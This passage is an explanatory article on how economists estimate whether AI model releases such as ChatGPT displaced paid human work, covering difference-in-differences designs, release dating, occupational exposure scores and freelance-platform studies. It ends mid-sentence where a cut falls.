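# Measuring Whether an AI Model Release Displaced Human Work

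## What it means for a release to displace work

Displacement is a fall in paid human work, whether in jobs, hours, contracts or earnings, compared with what would have happened without a new technology. When the technology is an artificial intelligence (AI) model, economists date its arrival by its release, the day a named model or tool became available to users. The best-known case is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code on request. To estimate how much work, if any, people who write prose or code for a living lost because of ChatGPT, economists use the methods they already use to study the effects of a new minimum wage or a change in health insurance.

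Displacement depends on what would have happened without the release. Economists call this the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. A translator who had forty contracts in 2022 and twenty-five in 2024 knows she has fifteen fewer, but not how many she would have lost anyway because a client closed or the economy slowed. Any measurement of displacement therefore has to estimate the counterfactual from something observable, usually the experience of other people whose work the release affected less.

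### A gap rather than a count of dismissals

The amount of work can fall short of its counterfactual while still growing. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, tracked U.S. employment of coders, meaning workers in the most programming-intensive occupations, who hold about 3.7 percent of all jobs. Coder employment grew by nearly 5 percent a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1 percent a year afterwards. To isolate the slowdown specific to coders, the two Federal Reserve economists built a counterfactual in which coders kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry while the industries grew or shrank as they actually did. Relative to that benchmark, growth in coder employment has been about 3 percent a year lower since ChatGPT than before it. Over three years, on a base of about 5.8 million jobs, that compounds to roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs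 than would otherwise have existed.

Crane and Soto do not interpret this estimate as 500,000 jobs eliminated. Many of the missing coders will have found work in other occupations, some of which may now use more of their coding skill, and the estimate leaves out any extra demand for labour that higher productivity creates elsewhere. Nor should we expect the statistics to show half a million more unemployed coders.

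Layoffs are a poor measure of displacement. A company may blame AI for fifty dismissals it would have made anyway, in which case the AI displaced no one. A company can also displace fifty jobs without dismissing anyone, if the new tool leads it not to replace employees who leave. Time saved on a task doesn't establish displacement either, because a copywriter who finishes by noon may lose half their pay or may take on a second client. The hardest displacement to find in any record is a job that a firm never advertised, since nobody lost it and no payroll entry ended. It still counts in full if the firm would have advertised the job without the release. This kind of displacement may even come before any gain in productivity. Crane and Soto point out that where hiring and firing are costly, a firm that merely expects AI to replace labour soon may freeze hiring now.

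### Why faster work can mean more jobs

Suppose an agency sells 100 product descriptions a week and each takes a writer two hours, so it pays for 200 hours. An AI tool cuts the time to one hour, and the agency halves its price. If buyers now order 150 descriptions a week, the agency needs 150 hours, a quarter fewer than before. If they order 200, it still needs 200 hours, and if they order 300, it needs 300 hours and has to hire. Employment falls if orders less than double and rises if they more than double.

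Economists describe the buyers' response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is a constant $\varepsilon$ and the price falls in proportion to the labour per unit, halving that labour multiplies total hours by $2^{\varepsilon-1}$. Hours shrink if $\varepsilon$ is below one and grow if it is above one. If an agency keeps part of the saving as profit, the price falls less, so buyers purchase less and total hours are lower than if it had passed on the full saving.

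Productivity gains have both raised and reduced employment, sometimes in the same industry. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, used two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars and found that manufacturing employment grew along with productivity for a century or more, because demand was highly elastic. Later, demand became satiated, and further productivity gains reduced employment.

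Bank tellers are a harder case. Cash machines took over much of their original work, but in Crane and Soto's data the number of tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980. Banks opened more branches because regulation changed and branches became cheaper, and each new branch still employed a few tellers. If tellers had kept their share of banking jobs, there would have been far more of them, so the machines displaced many tellers relative to that counterfactual. But if the machines helped banking grow, the industry would have been smaller without them, and they displaced fewer tellers than that comparison suggests. The method used for coders also misses this effect, because it takes each industry's growth as given.

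Crane and Soto regard the direction of the effect on coding work as an open empirical question. They think an elastic response is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products around cheap software. Displacement measured two years after a release could therefore shrink or reverse by the tenth year.

### Difference-in-differences

The commonest way to estimate the counterfactual is difference-in-differences, a method that Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace back to medical investigations of the 1840s and 1850s. It compares a treated group, the work that the researcher expects the release to affect, with a control group of less exposed work. The first studies of ChatGPT and freelancers took this form. In an invented example, a platform records these monthly contracts:

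| | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (treated group) | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Manual work (control group) | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | **−15** |

With $\bar{Y}$ for the average outcome, the estimate is

$$\hat{\tau} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{treated, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{treated, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{control, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control, before}})$$

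which here gives (80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15. The same arithmetic in another order shows where the counterfactual comes from. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, describe it as the treated group's starting level plus the control group's change: 100 − 5 = 95 writing contracts in a world without the release. The platform recorded 80.

Even before any question of cause arises, the choice of units and weights can change the answer. Suppose writing contracts fell from 200 to 160 while the control group lost five contracts, or five percent. A counterfactual that subtracts five contracts gives 195 and an effect of −35, while one that subtracts five percent gives 190 and an effect of −30. Baker and colleagues show the effect of weighting in their analysis of how the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, affected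 adult deaths in 2014. They find an increase of 0.1 deaths per 100,000 when they count every county equally, and a decrease of 2.6 when they weight counties by population. The first figure describes the average county and the second the average adult. Averaging over occupations involves the same choice, between the average occupation and the average worker.

With data for many months, a researcher can make the comparison separately for each one. Economists call this an event study, and they usually run it as a regression:

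$$Y_{it} = a_i + l_t + \sum_{k \neq -1} b_k \, D_i \, 1\{t = k\} + e_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for unit $i$ (a worker, a firm or an occupation) in month $t$, counted from the release, so that month −1 is the last one before it. Each unit has a constant $a_i$, which accounts for lasting differences such as some occupations always being larger than others. Each month has a constant $l_t$, which accounts for whatever affects all units alike, such as a holiday season. $D_i$ is 1 for the treated group and 0 for the control group, and $1\{t=k\}$ is 1 in month $k$ and 0 otherwise, so the coefficient $b_k$ applies only to treated units in month $k$. The error $e_{it}$ is whatever remains. The sum leaves out month −1 because the regression needs a baseline, so each $b_k$ is the change in the gap between the two groups from month −1 to month $k$. In the simplest case, this is the calculation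 in the table, repeated for each month.

Researchers plot the $b_k$ in order, with a vertical bar through each to show its uncertainty. The points before the release should lie near zero, because the groups should have moved together until then. After the release, a sudden drop suggests an immediate effect, and a gradual decline suggests an effect that grew as people adopted the tool. If the decline starts before the release, the groups were already diverging, which economists call a pre-trend.

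Flat pre-release estimates are weaker evidence of parallel trends than they look. In Baker and colleagues' Medicaid data, none of the pre-expansion estimates differs significantly from zero, but they average about 2.3 deaths per 100,000, larger in magnitude than all but one of the post-expansion estimates. A noisy study can fail to detect a pre-trend large enough to explain its whole result.

### What the estimate takes for granted

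The figure of −15 is the effect of the release only if three assumptions hold. One is parallel trends, which means that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. Writing and manual work can differ in size or pay, but the assumption fails if writing was heading for a worse year than manual work anyway. No data can confirm the assumption directly, because we can't observe what would have happened without the release. Data from the months before the release can only make it more or less believable. Baker and colleagues add that it has to hold in every month up to the one under study, so an estimate of the effect after five years rests on a stronger assumption than an estimate after one year.

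No anticipation means that the release had no effect before its date. If clients who had seen early versions of the tool cut their writing contracts from 100 to 90 in the months beforehand, the "before" figure is 90, the fall to 80 is only 10, and the estimate shrinks from −15 to −5. Moving the date back to the first announcement may help. The event-study graph will not always reveal the problem. As *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains, a gap that opens before the event may come from anticipation, a failure of parallel trends, or both.

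The last assumption is that there is no spillover, so the release does not affect the control group through the treated one. If the table counted workers instead of contracts, and ten displaced writers took up manual work, the manual group would end at 105 rather than 95, and the estimate would become −20 − 5 = −25. But writing would still have lost only 15 workers to the release, and the two groups together only 5. Economists therefore distinguish the total effect on all work from the relative effect, which is the gap that opened between exposed and less exposed work and is the one difference-in-differences measures.

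### A release that reaches everyone on one day

Medicaid suits the method well because some states expanded the programme in 2014, others in 2015, 2016 or 2019, and ten had not done so by 2024. This gives researchers several dates and a group of states without the expansion. ChatGPT, by contrast, became available across most of the world on a single day. Adoption, meaning actual use by a worker or firm, varied in speed, but opening an account was as easy for a bricklayer as for a copywriter.

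If a release affects both groups, and the groups would have followed parallel trends without it, a difference-in-differences estimate gives the difference between the two effects but not either effect by itself. Shahn (2023), in *Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group*, shows this by comparing men with women under a policy that applies to everyone. Xu, Zhao and Ding (2024), in *Factorial Difference-in-Differences*, reach the same result for any event that affects all units. In the invented table, −15 fits a release that removed 15 writing contracts and left manual work unchanged. It fits equally well a loss of 25 in writing and 10 in manual work, or a loss of 5 in writing and a gain of 10 in manual work. To choose the first reading, a researcher has to assume that the release did not affect the control group and defend that assumption case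 by case, which is easier for bricklayers than for editors.

Much then depends on how little exposure the least exposed work has. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers* (de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues, 2025) studies events that reach every group in different doses, where "no true control groups" exist, and proposes using groups whose dose is close to zero as controls. This can work for the removal of the threat of higher American tariffs on Chinese goods, because the threatened rise was close to zero for some industries. It fails for a television channel launched in Russia in 1996, which reached at least 28 percent of people in every region. There, the range of effects consistent with the data was too wide to be informative.

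Relying on a single date is also a problem because the estimate includes anything else that hurt writers or coders more than other workers around November 2022. Crane and Soto list several candidates for the software industry, among them the rise in interest rates from March 2022 and a tax change that year that made research spending, including many developers' salaries, more expensive. When a tool arrives in different places at different times, a similar coincidence would have to occur at each date to produce the same pattern. The single date is also imprecise, since GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type, was available before ChatGPT, and better models have followed.

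These difficulties determine the order of steps in a study. The researcher fixes the release date, then decides which work was exposed, usually with a score for how much of an occupation an AI model can do. The next step is to find data that record that work often enough, and for long enough before and after the release, to estimate the effect. The researcher then tests rival causes and looks for better comparisons, such as firms that got the same tool in different months. After that, the researcher calculates the smallest effect the study could have detected, because a result of zero is hard to interpret without it. The researcher can then work out what the estimated gap implies for total employment. Any forecast of future automation comes last, because errors in all the earlier steps carry over into it.

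## Choosing the release date and the exposed work

A difference-in-differences study needs a date that separates "before" from "after" and a rule that sorts work into treated and control groups. Changing either one can halve an estimate or reverse its sign, even with the same employment data and regression.

### Launch, access and adoption

Studies of ChatGPT usually start at its public launch on 30 November 2022. This date is useful because no worker or client chose it, so a translator whose business was already failing, for example, could not have influenced it.

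The disadvantage is that few people use a new tool straight away. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which half of workers in exposed Danish occupations had used ChatGPT by late 2023, and 39 percent of working-age American adults had used some generative AI by August 2024. By early 2026, 36 percent of British workers and 43 percent of American workers reported using it at work, according to the latest revision of *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025). An estimate that starts at the launch therefore measures the effect of making the tool available, which in the first months is much smaller than the effect of using it. If clients who adopt ChatGPT buy half as many articles, and a fifth of clients have adopted it after six months, purchases have fallen by only 10 percent.

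A researcher can instead measure changes from the date each firm or worker adopted the tool. This brings the estimate closer to actual use, but firms and workers choose when to adopt. One firm may buy an AI tool because it is already cutting costs, and another because it is growing faster than it can hire. The change in staffing around the purchase then reflects the firm's situation as well as the tool's effect. Adoption data can also miss affected workers. A translator can lose work to ChatGPT without using it, if her clients use it themselves, and a survey of translators' own AI use would count her as untreated.

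The date when companies got access falls between the two. Some companies buy accounts for their staff, and others use an application programming interface (API), which lets them build the model into their own software. API access may matter more for displacement than the public launch, since a company that automates its customer service does it through software. Access dates differ between companies, outsiders rarely know them, and each company usually chose its own. They become useful when an employer gives out access in batches for reasons unrelated to staffing.

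A study of how coding tools affected programmers could justify starting in 2021, 2022 or 2023. GitHub let selected developers try Copilot in June 2021 and opened it to all individual developers in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023, but developers had to join a waiting list for the API.

### Early access and leaks

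Early access can break the assumption of no anticipation, because companies that have it could reorganise their work before the official release date. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) ran their analysis on an early version of GPT-4 and mention seeing capabilities in development with OpenAI's launch partners. Early changes by such partners hardly matter in data on a whole market. If the partners buy 2 percent of all writing and halve their purchases before release, the baseline falls by 1 percent. In a study of the partners themselves, these early changes could hide most of the effect.

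A leak or an announcement tells many people about a model before its release. A client who hears in January that a better model will arrive in March may put off a translation project until then, which lowers the baseline and hides part of the loss. Freelancers who expect the market to collapse may instead accept every job they can get before the release, which raises the baseline and exaggerates the loss.

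The simplest remedy is to leave out the months around the release. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) drops November and December 2022 from its study of ChatGPT and freelancers, partly because of possible anticipation and partly because of the holidays. Dropping months works only if the early access began during those months. The study's "before" period for web developers runs from May to October 2022, and Copilot's general release came in June. If Copilot had already changed how much work developers took on, the study measures what ChatGPT added to that change. Moving the baseline back to 2021 would avoid Copilot's general release but would require assuming parallel trends over a longer period.

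### Overlapping releases

GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. Contracts, hiring and payrolls take months or years to respond, so a period long enough to measure the response to one release will often include the next.

Suppose clients adopt ChatGPT gradually, and writers lose 2 contracts in the first month, 4 in the second, and so on up to 12 in the sixth. A second model arrives at the start of the fourth month and has no effect. The average loss is 4 contracts in months one to three and 10 in months four to six, so a study with one step at each release would attribute a loss of 4 to the first model and a further loss of 6 to the second. A study with a single step at the first release would instead attribute the effects of all later models to the first.

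The researcher can end the window before the next release, which for ChatGPT leaves about three and a half months. A longer window is also valid if the researcher reports the result as the joint effect of ChatGPT and its successors up to a stated month. Separating the effects of the releases requires assuming how the first effect would have grown alone, and no data from after the second release can test that assumption. Financial prices react fast enough that a study of bond yields can use 30 release dates, but translation markets react more slowly.

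### Separating ChatGPT 3.5 from 4.0

Qiao and colleagues tried to separate the effects of two releases using data from a freelance platform with clients and workers in more than 180 countries. They collected the work histories of 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and 6,293 construction designers, and removed anyone who had accepted no job before November 2022. For each worker and month, they counted the jobs accepted in the worker's main field and added up the earnings. The data cover May to October 2022 and January to October 2023.

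Qiao and colleagues used construction designers as the control group because Eloundou and colleagues had rated construction among the industries ChatGPT would affect least. Translators and construction designers differ in experience and pay, so Qiao and colleagues used propensity score matching to pair individuals with similar records before the release. This method estimates each person's probability of belonging to the treated group, here from experience, number of past jobs, prices, hourly rates and client ratings, and pairs people with nearly equal probabilities. The matching kept 2,276 workers for the translation comparison and 3,139 for web development, so the results describe translators and developers who resemble construction designers on these measures.

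After ChatGPT's release, translators accepted 9.0 percent fewer jobs than their matches and earned 29.7 percent less. Web developers accepted 6.4 percent more jobs and earned 66.5 percent more. The earnings percentages are less reliable than the job counts because the analysis uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm. A typical freelancer in the data accepted no job in their main field in about four of every five months. The analysis keeps those months, so it must replace the zeros with another value, and the size of the percentage depends on the value chosen. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

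To split the effect between two releases, Qiao and colleagues estimated

$$Y_{it} = \beta_1\,\text{GPT3.5}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{GPT4}_{it} + \text{controls}$$

The first indicator equals 1 for treated workers at all times after ChatGPT's launch. The second equals 1 for them after 14 March 2023, so $\beta_2$ is the change after GPT-4 on top of $\beta_1$. The treated markets are translation, web development and eleven others, each compared with construction designers. Some of the estimates for log job counts, which are close to proportional changes, appear below.

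| Market | After ChatGPT 3.5 | Further change after 4.0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing strategy | +0.131 | +0.074 | +0.205 |
| Web development | +0.061 | +0.001 | +0.062 |
| Translation | −0.074 | −0.025 | −0.099 |
| Business writing | −0.045 | −0.043 | −0.088 |
| Information security | +0.106 | −0.064 | +0.042 |
| Financial planning | +0.100 | −0.032 | +0.068 |

Qiao and colleagues sort the thirteen markets into three patterns. Six gained after both the ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 releases, including marketing, web development and photography. Translation, business writing and language tutoring lost after both. Information security, financial planning, community management and contract law gained after 3.5 and lost after 4.0. No market lost first and gained later. The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2026), keeps these three patterns.

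The published monthly estimates for translators show which months produce these numbers. The first coefficient, −0.074, equals the average gap in January and February 2023 minus the average gap before the release. The second, −0.025, is how much wider the gap was on average from March to October than in those two months. The estimate for ChatGPT 3.5 therefore uses only two months of data from after its release, and any change in the gap after February counts as an effect of GPT-4, even if it came from the gradual spread of the older model. Qiao and colleagues suggest that translators' losses deepened after March because employers needed time to judge whether ChatGPT could replace a translator. That explanation competes with their reading of the second coefficient as the effect of a better model.

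The gain-then-loss pattern is weaker than its name suggests. In all four markets the two coefficients sum to a positive number, so these freelancers lost only part of their earlier gain and had more work after GPT-4 than before ChatGPT, relative to construction designers. Only two of the four declines in job counts are statistically significant, both at the lenient 10 percent level, and none of the declines in earnings is.

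Construction designers may also be a poor control group. Ten of the thirteen markets gained relative to them after ChatGPT's release, and photographers gained the most, with about 24 percent more jobs. It is hard to see why a text chatbot would help photographers so much. If demand for construction design fell in 2023 for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, every other market would look better than it was, and translators' true losses would be larger than estimated. The groups moved together before the release, but that does not rule out a later slump in construction design.

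### The inflection-point model

Qiao and colleagues explain the opposite effects with a model of competition in which each of $n$ freelancers decides how much work to supply, and the price falls as their combined supply rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. Let $a$, between 0 and 1, be the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete. The cost of a unit of work is $(1-a)c$, so better AI makes freelancers cheaper to run. The price is

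$$p = S(a) - b\sum_i q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the quantity freelancer $i$ supplies, $b$ is how fast the price falls with supply, and $S(a)$ is the market potential, roughly the demand for human work. It shrinks as AI improves, because more clients use the AI instead. Each freelancer maximises profit given what the others supply, and the result is

$$q = \frac{S(a) - (1-a)c}{b(n+1)}$$

A small improvement in AI cuts costs at the rate $c$ and reduces the market potential at the rate $-S'(a)$, where $S'(a)$ is negative. Freelancers get more work while $c$ is greater than $-S'(a)$ and less work once it is smaller. The inflection point $a^*$ is where the two rates are equal, so $S'(a^*) + c = 0$.

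In an invented market with nine freelancers, $b = 1$, $c = 40$ and $S(a) = 100 - 50a^2$, the turning point is at $a = 0.4$.

| Share of tasks AI can complete | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work per freelancer | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Two releases that move AI from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.4 bring two gains. Moving from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.8 brings a gain and then a loss, and releases that start from 0.4 bring only losses. A loss cannot be followed by a gain, because AI does not get worse and the curve has a single peak.

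The single peak comes from an assumption about demand. Qiao and colleagues assume that $S(a)$ is concave, meaning that clients leave faster and faster as AI improves, because recommendations spread and businesses build specialised software. But clients may instead leave quickly at first, as AI takes the cheap, routine jobs, until those who remain insist on a human and barely respond to further improvements. In that case, freelancers could lose at first and gain later. The model also holds the number of freelancers fixed, although a tool that makes web development easier may attract newcomers who divide the extra work among themselves.

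Qiao and colleagues treat the absence of a loss-then-gain market as support for the model. However, only three markets lost after the first release, and seven of the thirteen had a negative second coefficient. If those seven were chosen at random, they would include all three early losers about 12 percent of the time. Nobody measured $a$ or located $a^*$ for any market either. The three patterns are consistent with an inflection point, but testing it would require predicting in advance which market turns next. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot yet make quantitative predictions.

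### Rating tasks

Qiao and colleagues could pick whole markets by hand, and other researchers who use freelance data cluster job posts by the skills required. A study of the whole labour market covers hundreds of occupations, so it needs an exposure score to rank them all.

The most widely used score comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who were mostly at OpenAI. They labelled the tasks in O\*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 19,265 tasks for 1,016 occupations. A task is E1 if a language model alone, through a chat window, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It is E2 if halving the time would require additional software built on the model, and E0 otherwise. Human annotators experienced in reviewing model outputs labelled the tasks, and so did GPT-4.

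Eloundou and colleagues scored each occupation by averaging its task labels, counting the tasks that O\*NET marks as core twice. They calculated three versions of the score. Alpha, the lowest, counts only E1 tasks. Beta, their preferred version, also counts E2 tasks at half weight. Zeta, the highest, counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. For example, an invented occupation might have two core tasks labelled E1 and E2, and two supplemental tasks labelled E2 and E0. The weights are 2, 2, 1 and 1. Alpha is 2/6 = 0.33, beta is (2 + 1 + 0.5)/6 = 0.58 and zeta is 5/6 = 0.83.

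The share of workers who count as exposed depends heavily on which version of the score is used. According to the human labels, 3 percent of American workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and up to 49 percent do once additional software counts. Most of the exposure in the broader score therefore rests on annotators' judgements about software that did not yet exist. Eloundou and colleagues also state that their measure does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. A high score therefore identifies work that a release could change but does not predict whether employment in it will rise or fall.

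### Logs of actual use

Records of what people ask AI systems to do avoid some of this guesswork. Handa and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used one million conversations with its chatbot Claude from December 2024 and January 2025. They used a program that reports only aggregates to match each conversation to the closest O\*NET task, narrowing down from broad categories. They counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five users. About 36 percent of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4 percent had it in three quarters.

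These logs cover individual accounts and leave out business customers, whose use may matter most for jobs. They also record the task but not who performed it, so a question about nutrition counts towards dietitians' exposure even if it comes from someone planning their own meals. Counting such questions may help measure displacement, since that person might otherwise have paid a dietitian, but the logs don't show whether they would have.

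In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined feasibility ratings and Claude usage logs into a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if it is feasible for AI according to Eloundou and colleagues' labels and Claude's logs contain enough work-related use of it. Automated use, in which the AI completes the task, gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. They average across an occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each takes. If workers spend 40 percent of their time on a task that users automate, 20 percent on one where AI assists, 20 percent on one that AI could do but nobody uses it for, and 20 percent on meetings, observed exposure is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5.

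The two approaches can differ greatly. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks according to the ratings, while observed exposure covers 33 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have zero observed exposure, making them an obvious control group. But observed exposure depends on the 2023 ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out, about a similar hybrid score, that a measure built partly from theoretical feasibility cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption.

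### What happens when another model does the rating

An exposure score that measures a property of occupations should not depend much on the rater. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave Eloundou and colleagues' rubric and the same tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models gave the same label to as few as 57 percent of tasks. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold, from 0.14 to 0.51 according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which describes the same experiment. In an example from Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed.

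Yin and colleagues then ran the same difference-in-differences regressions with each set of scores. Estimates for individual workers varied 2.4-fold in size. Estimates for counties ranged from significantly negative to positive, depending on the rater. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes this as a reversal from predicted job losses to gains. But the positive estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so it is safer to conclude that the choice of rater determines whether the regressions find a significant effect.

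A difference in average scores is not enough to cause this. If one model rated every occupation twice as high as another did, the order of occupations would be identical, and a study comparing the top quarter with the bottom quarter would give the same answer. Such a study depends on the ranking, and the evidence on whether models rank occupations alike is mixed. Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings barely correlate. Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate British jobs and found rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, although the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* reports even closer agreement among three models, with correlations of about 0.97 between occupation scores, but those models answered a different question, which was whether AI could learn a task by reinforcement learning (training by trial and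 reward).

The wording of the rubric probably explains part of the disagreement, because raters who are asked "Could software built on this model halve the time?" may each imagine different software. Disagreement also depends on the type of work. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, report that the models in Yin and colleagues' experiment disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Ratings are more stable for purely physical or purely linguistic work, so comparing writers with bricklayers is safer than comparing occupations in the middle of the ranking.

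Raters can agree on a score and still be wrong, since they may all share the same bias. Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the GPT-4 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* and another popular index largely measure how cognitive an occupation is. If so, anything that hurts office work more than manual work after 2022 would look like an effect of AI.

### What happens when the logs come from another platform

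Exposure scores built from usage logs depend on who uses the platform. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) held the task ratings, the regression and the employment data fixed and varied only the logs. It used 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey of 2015 to 2024, with 2023 and 2024 as the years after ChatGPT's release. Ten exposure measures, from several waves of Claude data and from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, gave employment estimates that differed by up to a factor of 1.9. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points with the earliest Claude consumer data and 0.22 points with the latest.

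In a separate comparison, scores from Claude's consumer product gave significant negative estimates, while scores from its business API gave positive but insignificant ones. Anthropic launched a coding tool, Claude Code, between the second and third waves, and the share of conversations about computer and mathematical work rose from 28 percent in the first wave to 36 percent in the third. An occupation's score can therefore change because a new product brought in more programmers, even if the occupation itself did not change.

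To remove this effect, Yin and Ogut compare each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations and 3.4 percent of jobs, so the platform over-represents them about ninefold. Food preparation accounts for 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of jobs. Dividing each exposure score by the ratio of the two shares gives the exposure the platform would show if its users mirrored the workforce. This correction shrank the estimate based on Anthropic's composite score by 93 percent, from −0.139 to −0.010 percentage points, and it was no longer significant. The Copilot estimate shrank by 42 percent, from −0.191 to −0.110, and remained significant.

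Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the ends of a range, assuming that any remaining bias within occupations runs in the same direction. The corrected estimate may not be closer to the truth. Programmers may dominate the logs because they use AI more than cooks do, and dividing by their over-representation removes that information along with the bias. Yin and Ogut's comparison with a survey is consistent with this, since occupations that the platforms over-represent also report more AI use at work, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39. After the correction, the most exposed occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all of which are very large. The 93 percent shows how much of the result depends on who uses Claude, but some of that dependence may be a real effect of adoption. Neither estimate is a clean measure of displacement, since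 six of the ten measures show a pre-trend before 2022.

### How misclassified work biases the estimate

Suppose a release removes 20 contracts from every exposed occupation and none from the others. If the exposure score sorts every occupation correctly, the estimated effect is −20 contracts per occupation. Now suppose a quarter of the occupations in the treated group are not exposed, and a quarter of those in the control group are. The treated group loses 0.75 × 20 = 15 contracts per occupation on average and the control group loses 0.25 × 20 = 5, so the estimate is −10. Random sorting errors move the estimate towards zero, here by half.

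Sorting errors can cause worse problems when they are related to other changes in the economy. Suppose the release has no effect on anyone, but recruiters lose 12 contracts each because companies are hiring less. One rater considers recruiting exposed, and recruiters make up a quarter of the treated group. The treated group loses 3 contracts on average, the control group loses none, and the estimate is −3. Another rater, using the same data, considers recruiting unexposed, so recruiters make up a quarter of the control group and the estimate is +3. A change of sign between raters, like the one in Yin and colleagues' county estimates, can arise in this way.

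With scores that run along a scale, the same problem has a formula. Yin and Ogut write the measured score as $\lambda$ times true exposure plus an unrelated error, and let $\kappa$ be the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the error. If the true effect is $\beta$, the regression gives

$$\frac{\beta\lambda\kappa}{\lambda^2\kappa + 1}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\kappa = 4$, the estimate is 80 percent of the true effect because random error shrinks it. With $\lambda = 2$ and the same $\kappa$, as when a platform exaggerates the differences between occupations, it is 47 percent. When $\lambda$ is below one, the estimate can exceed the true effect. Standardising the scores, as Yin and Ogut do in their regressions, removes differences in scale but not the error.

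A researcher can reduce the danger by choosing the exposure score before looking at employment data, and by using a score from around the time of the release. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings describe what models could do in early 2023. They suit a study of ChatGPT's first year better than a study of a coding tool from 2026, but Lund and colleagues find them still in wide use. Having a newer model redo the ratings doesn't cleanly update them, because the changes reflect both new AI capabilities and differences in how that model applies the rubric.

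Using ranks instead of levels removes one source of disagreement among raters. To handle the rest, Henseke and colleagues recommend running the entire analysis once per rater, as they did for pay and job vacancies in Britain. Pay in more exposed occupations declined relative to pay in less exposed ones under all nine raters, although the decline had begun before ChatGPT. For vacancies, after they adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home, seven raters' scores gave significant positive estimates and two gave small negative ones, so an analysis with a single rater could have reported either result.

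## Estimating the effect with freelance-platform data

On an online freelance marketplace such as Upwork or Fiverr, a client posts a job, freelancers bid for it, and the client hires one of them and pays through the site. The site keeps a dated record of the post, the skills the client asked for, the bids and usually the pay. The first estimates of ChatGPT's effect on paid work came from these records, because clients there can react within days. For example, a company that buys product descriptions one at a time can stop ordering them. A company that employs a copywriter can't easily drop the part of her job that ChatGPT does well, because she also answers emails, sits in meetings and deals with customers, and changing her contract takes time, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains.

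### One study from raw data to estimate

For *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) downloaded the public profiles of Upwork freelancers in April 2023. Each profile lists past contracts, so a single download provides years of work history. Hui told his business school's news service (WashU Olin, 2023) that the researchers expected a quick effect because "there is little friction in this marketplace".

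Some freelancers arrange fake jobs to build up a reputation, so the study drops anyone whose first job paid less than 5 percent or more than 500 percent of the average of their first five. It keeps only people who offer services in a single occupation, about 85 percent of the total, because someone who both writes and codes belongs in neither group. It totals each person's new jobs and income monthly from January 2022 to April 2023 and caps the top 1 percent of values to keep a few huge contracts from skewing the averages. The ChatGPT analysis covers 79,322 freelancers, who on average started a job every two to three months and earned around $200 a month.

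The treated group consists of freelancers who offer writing, proofreading and copy-editing. Eloundou and colleagues had rated writing among the most exposed occupations, and people searched Google for "GPT writing" far more often than for "GPT" combined with any other service on the platform. The control group offers less affected services, such as administrative support, video editing and data entry. Freelancers in design and art appear in neither group, because image generators had reached them earlier in 2022. The regression is

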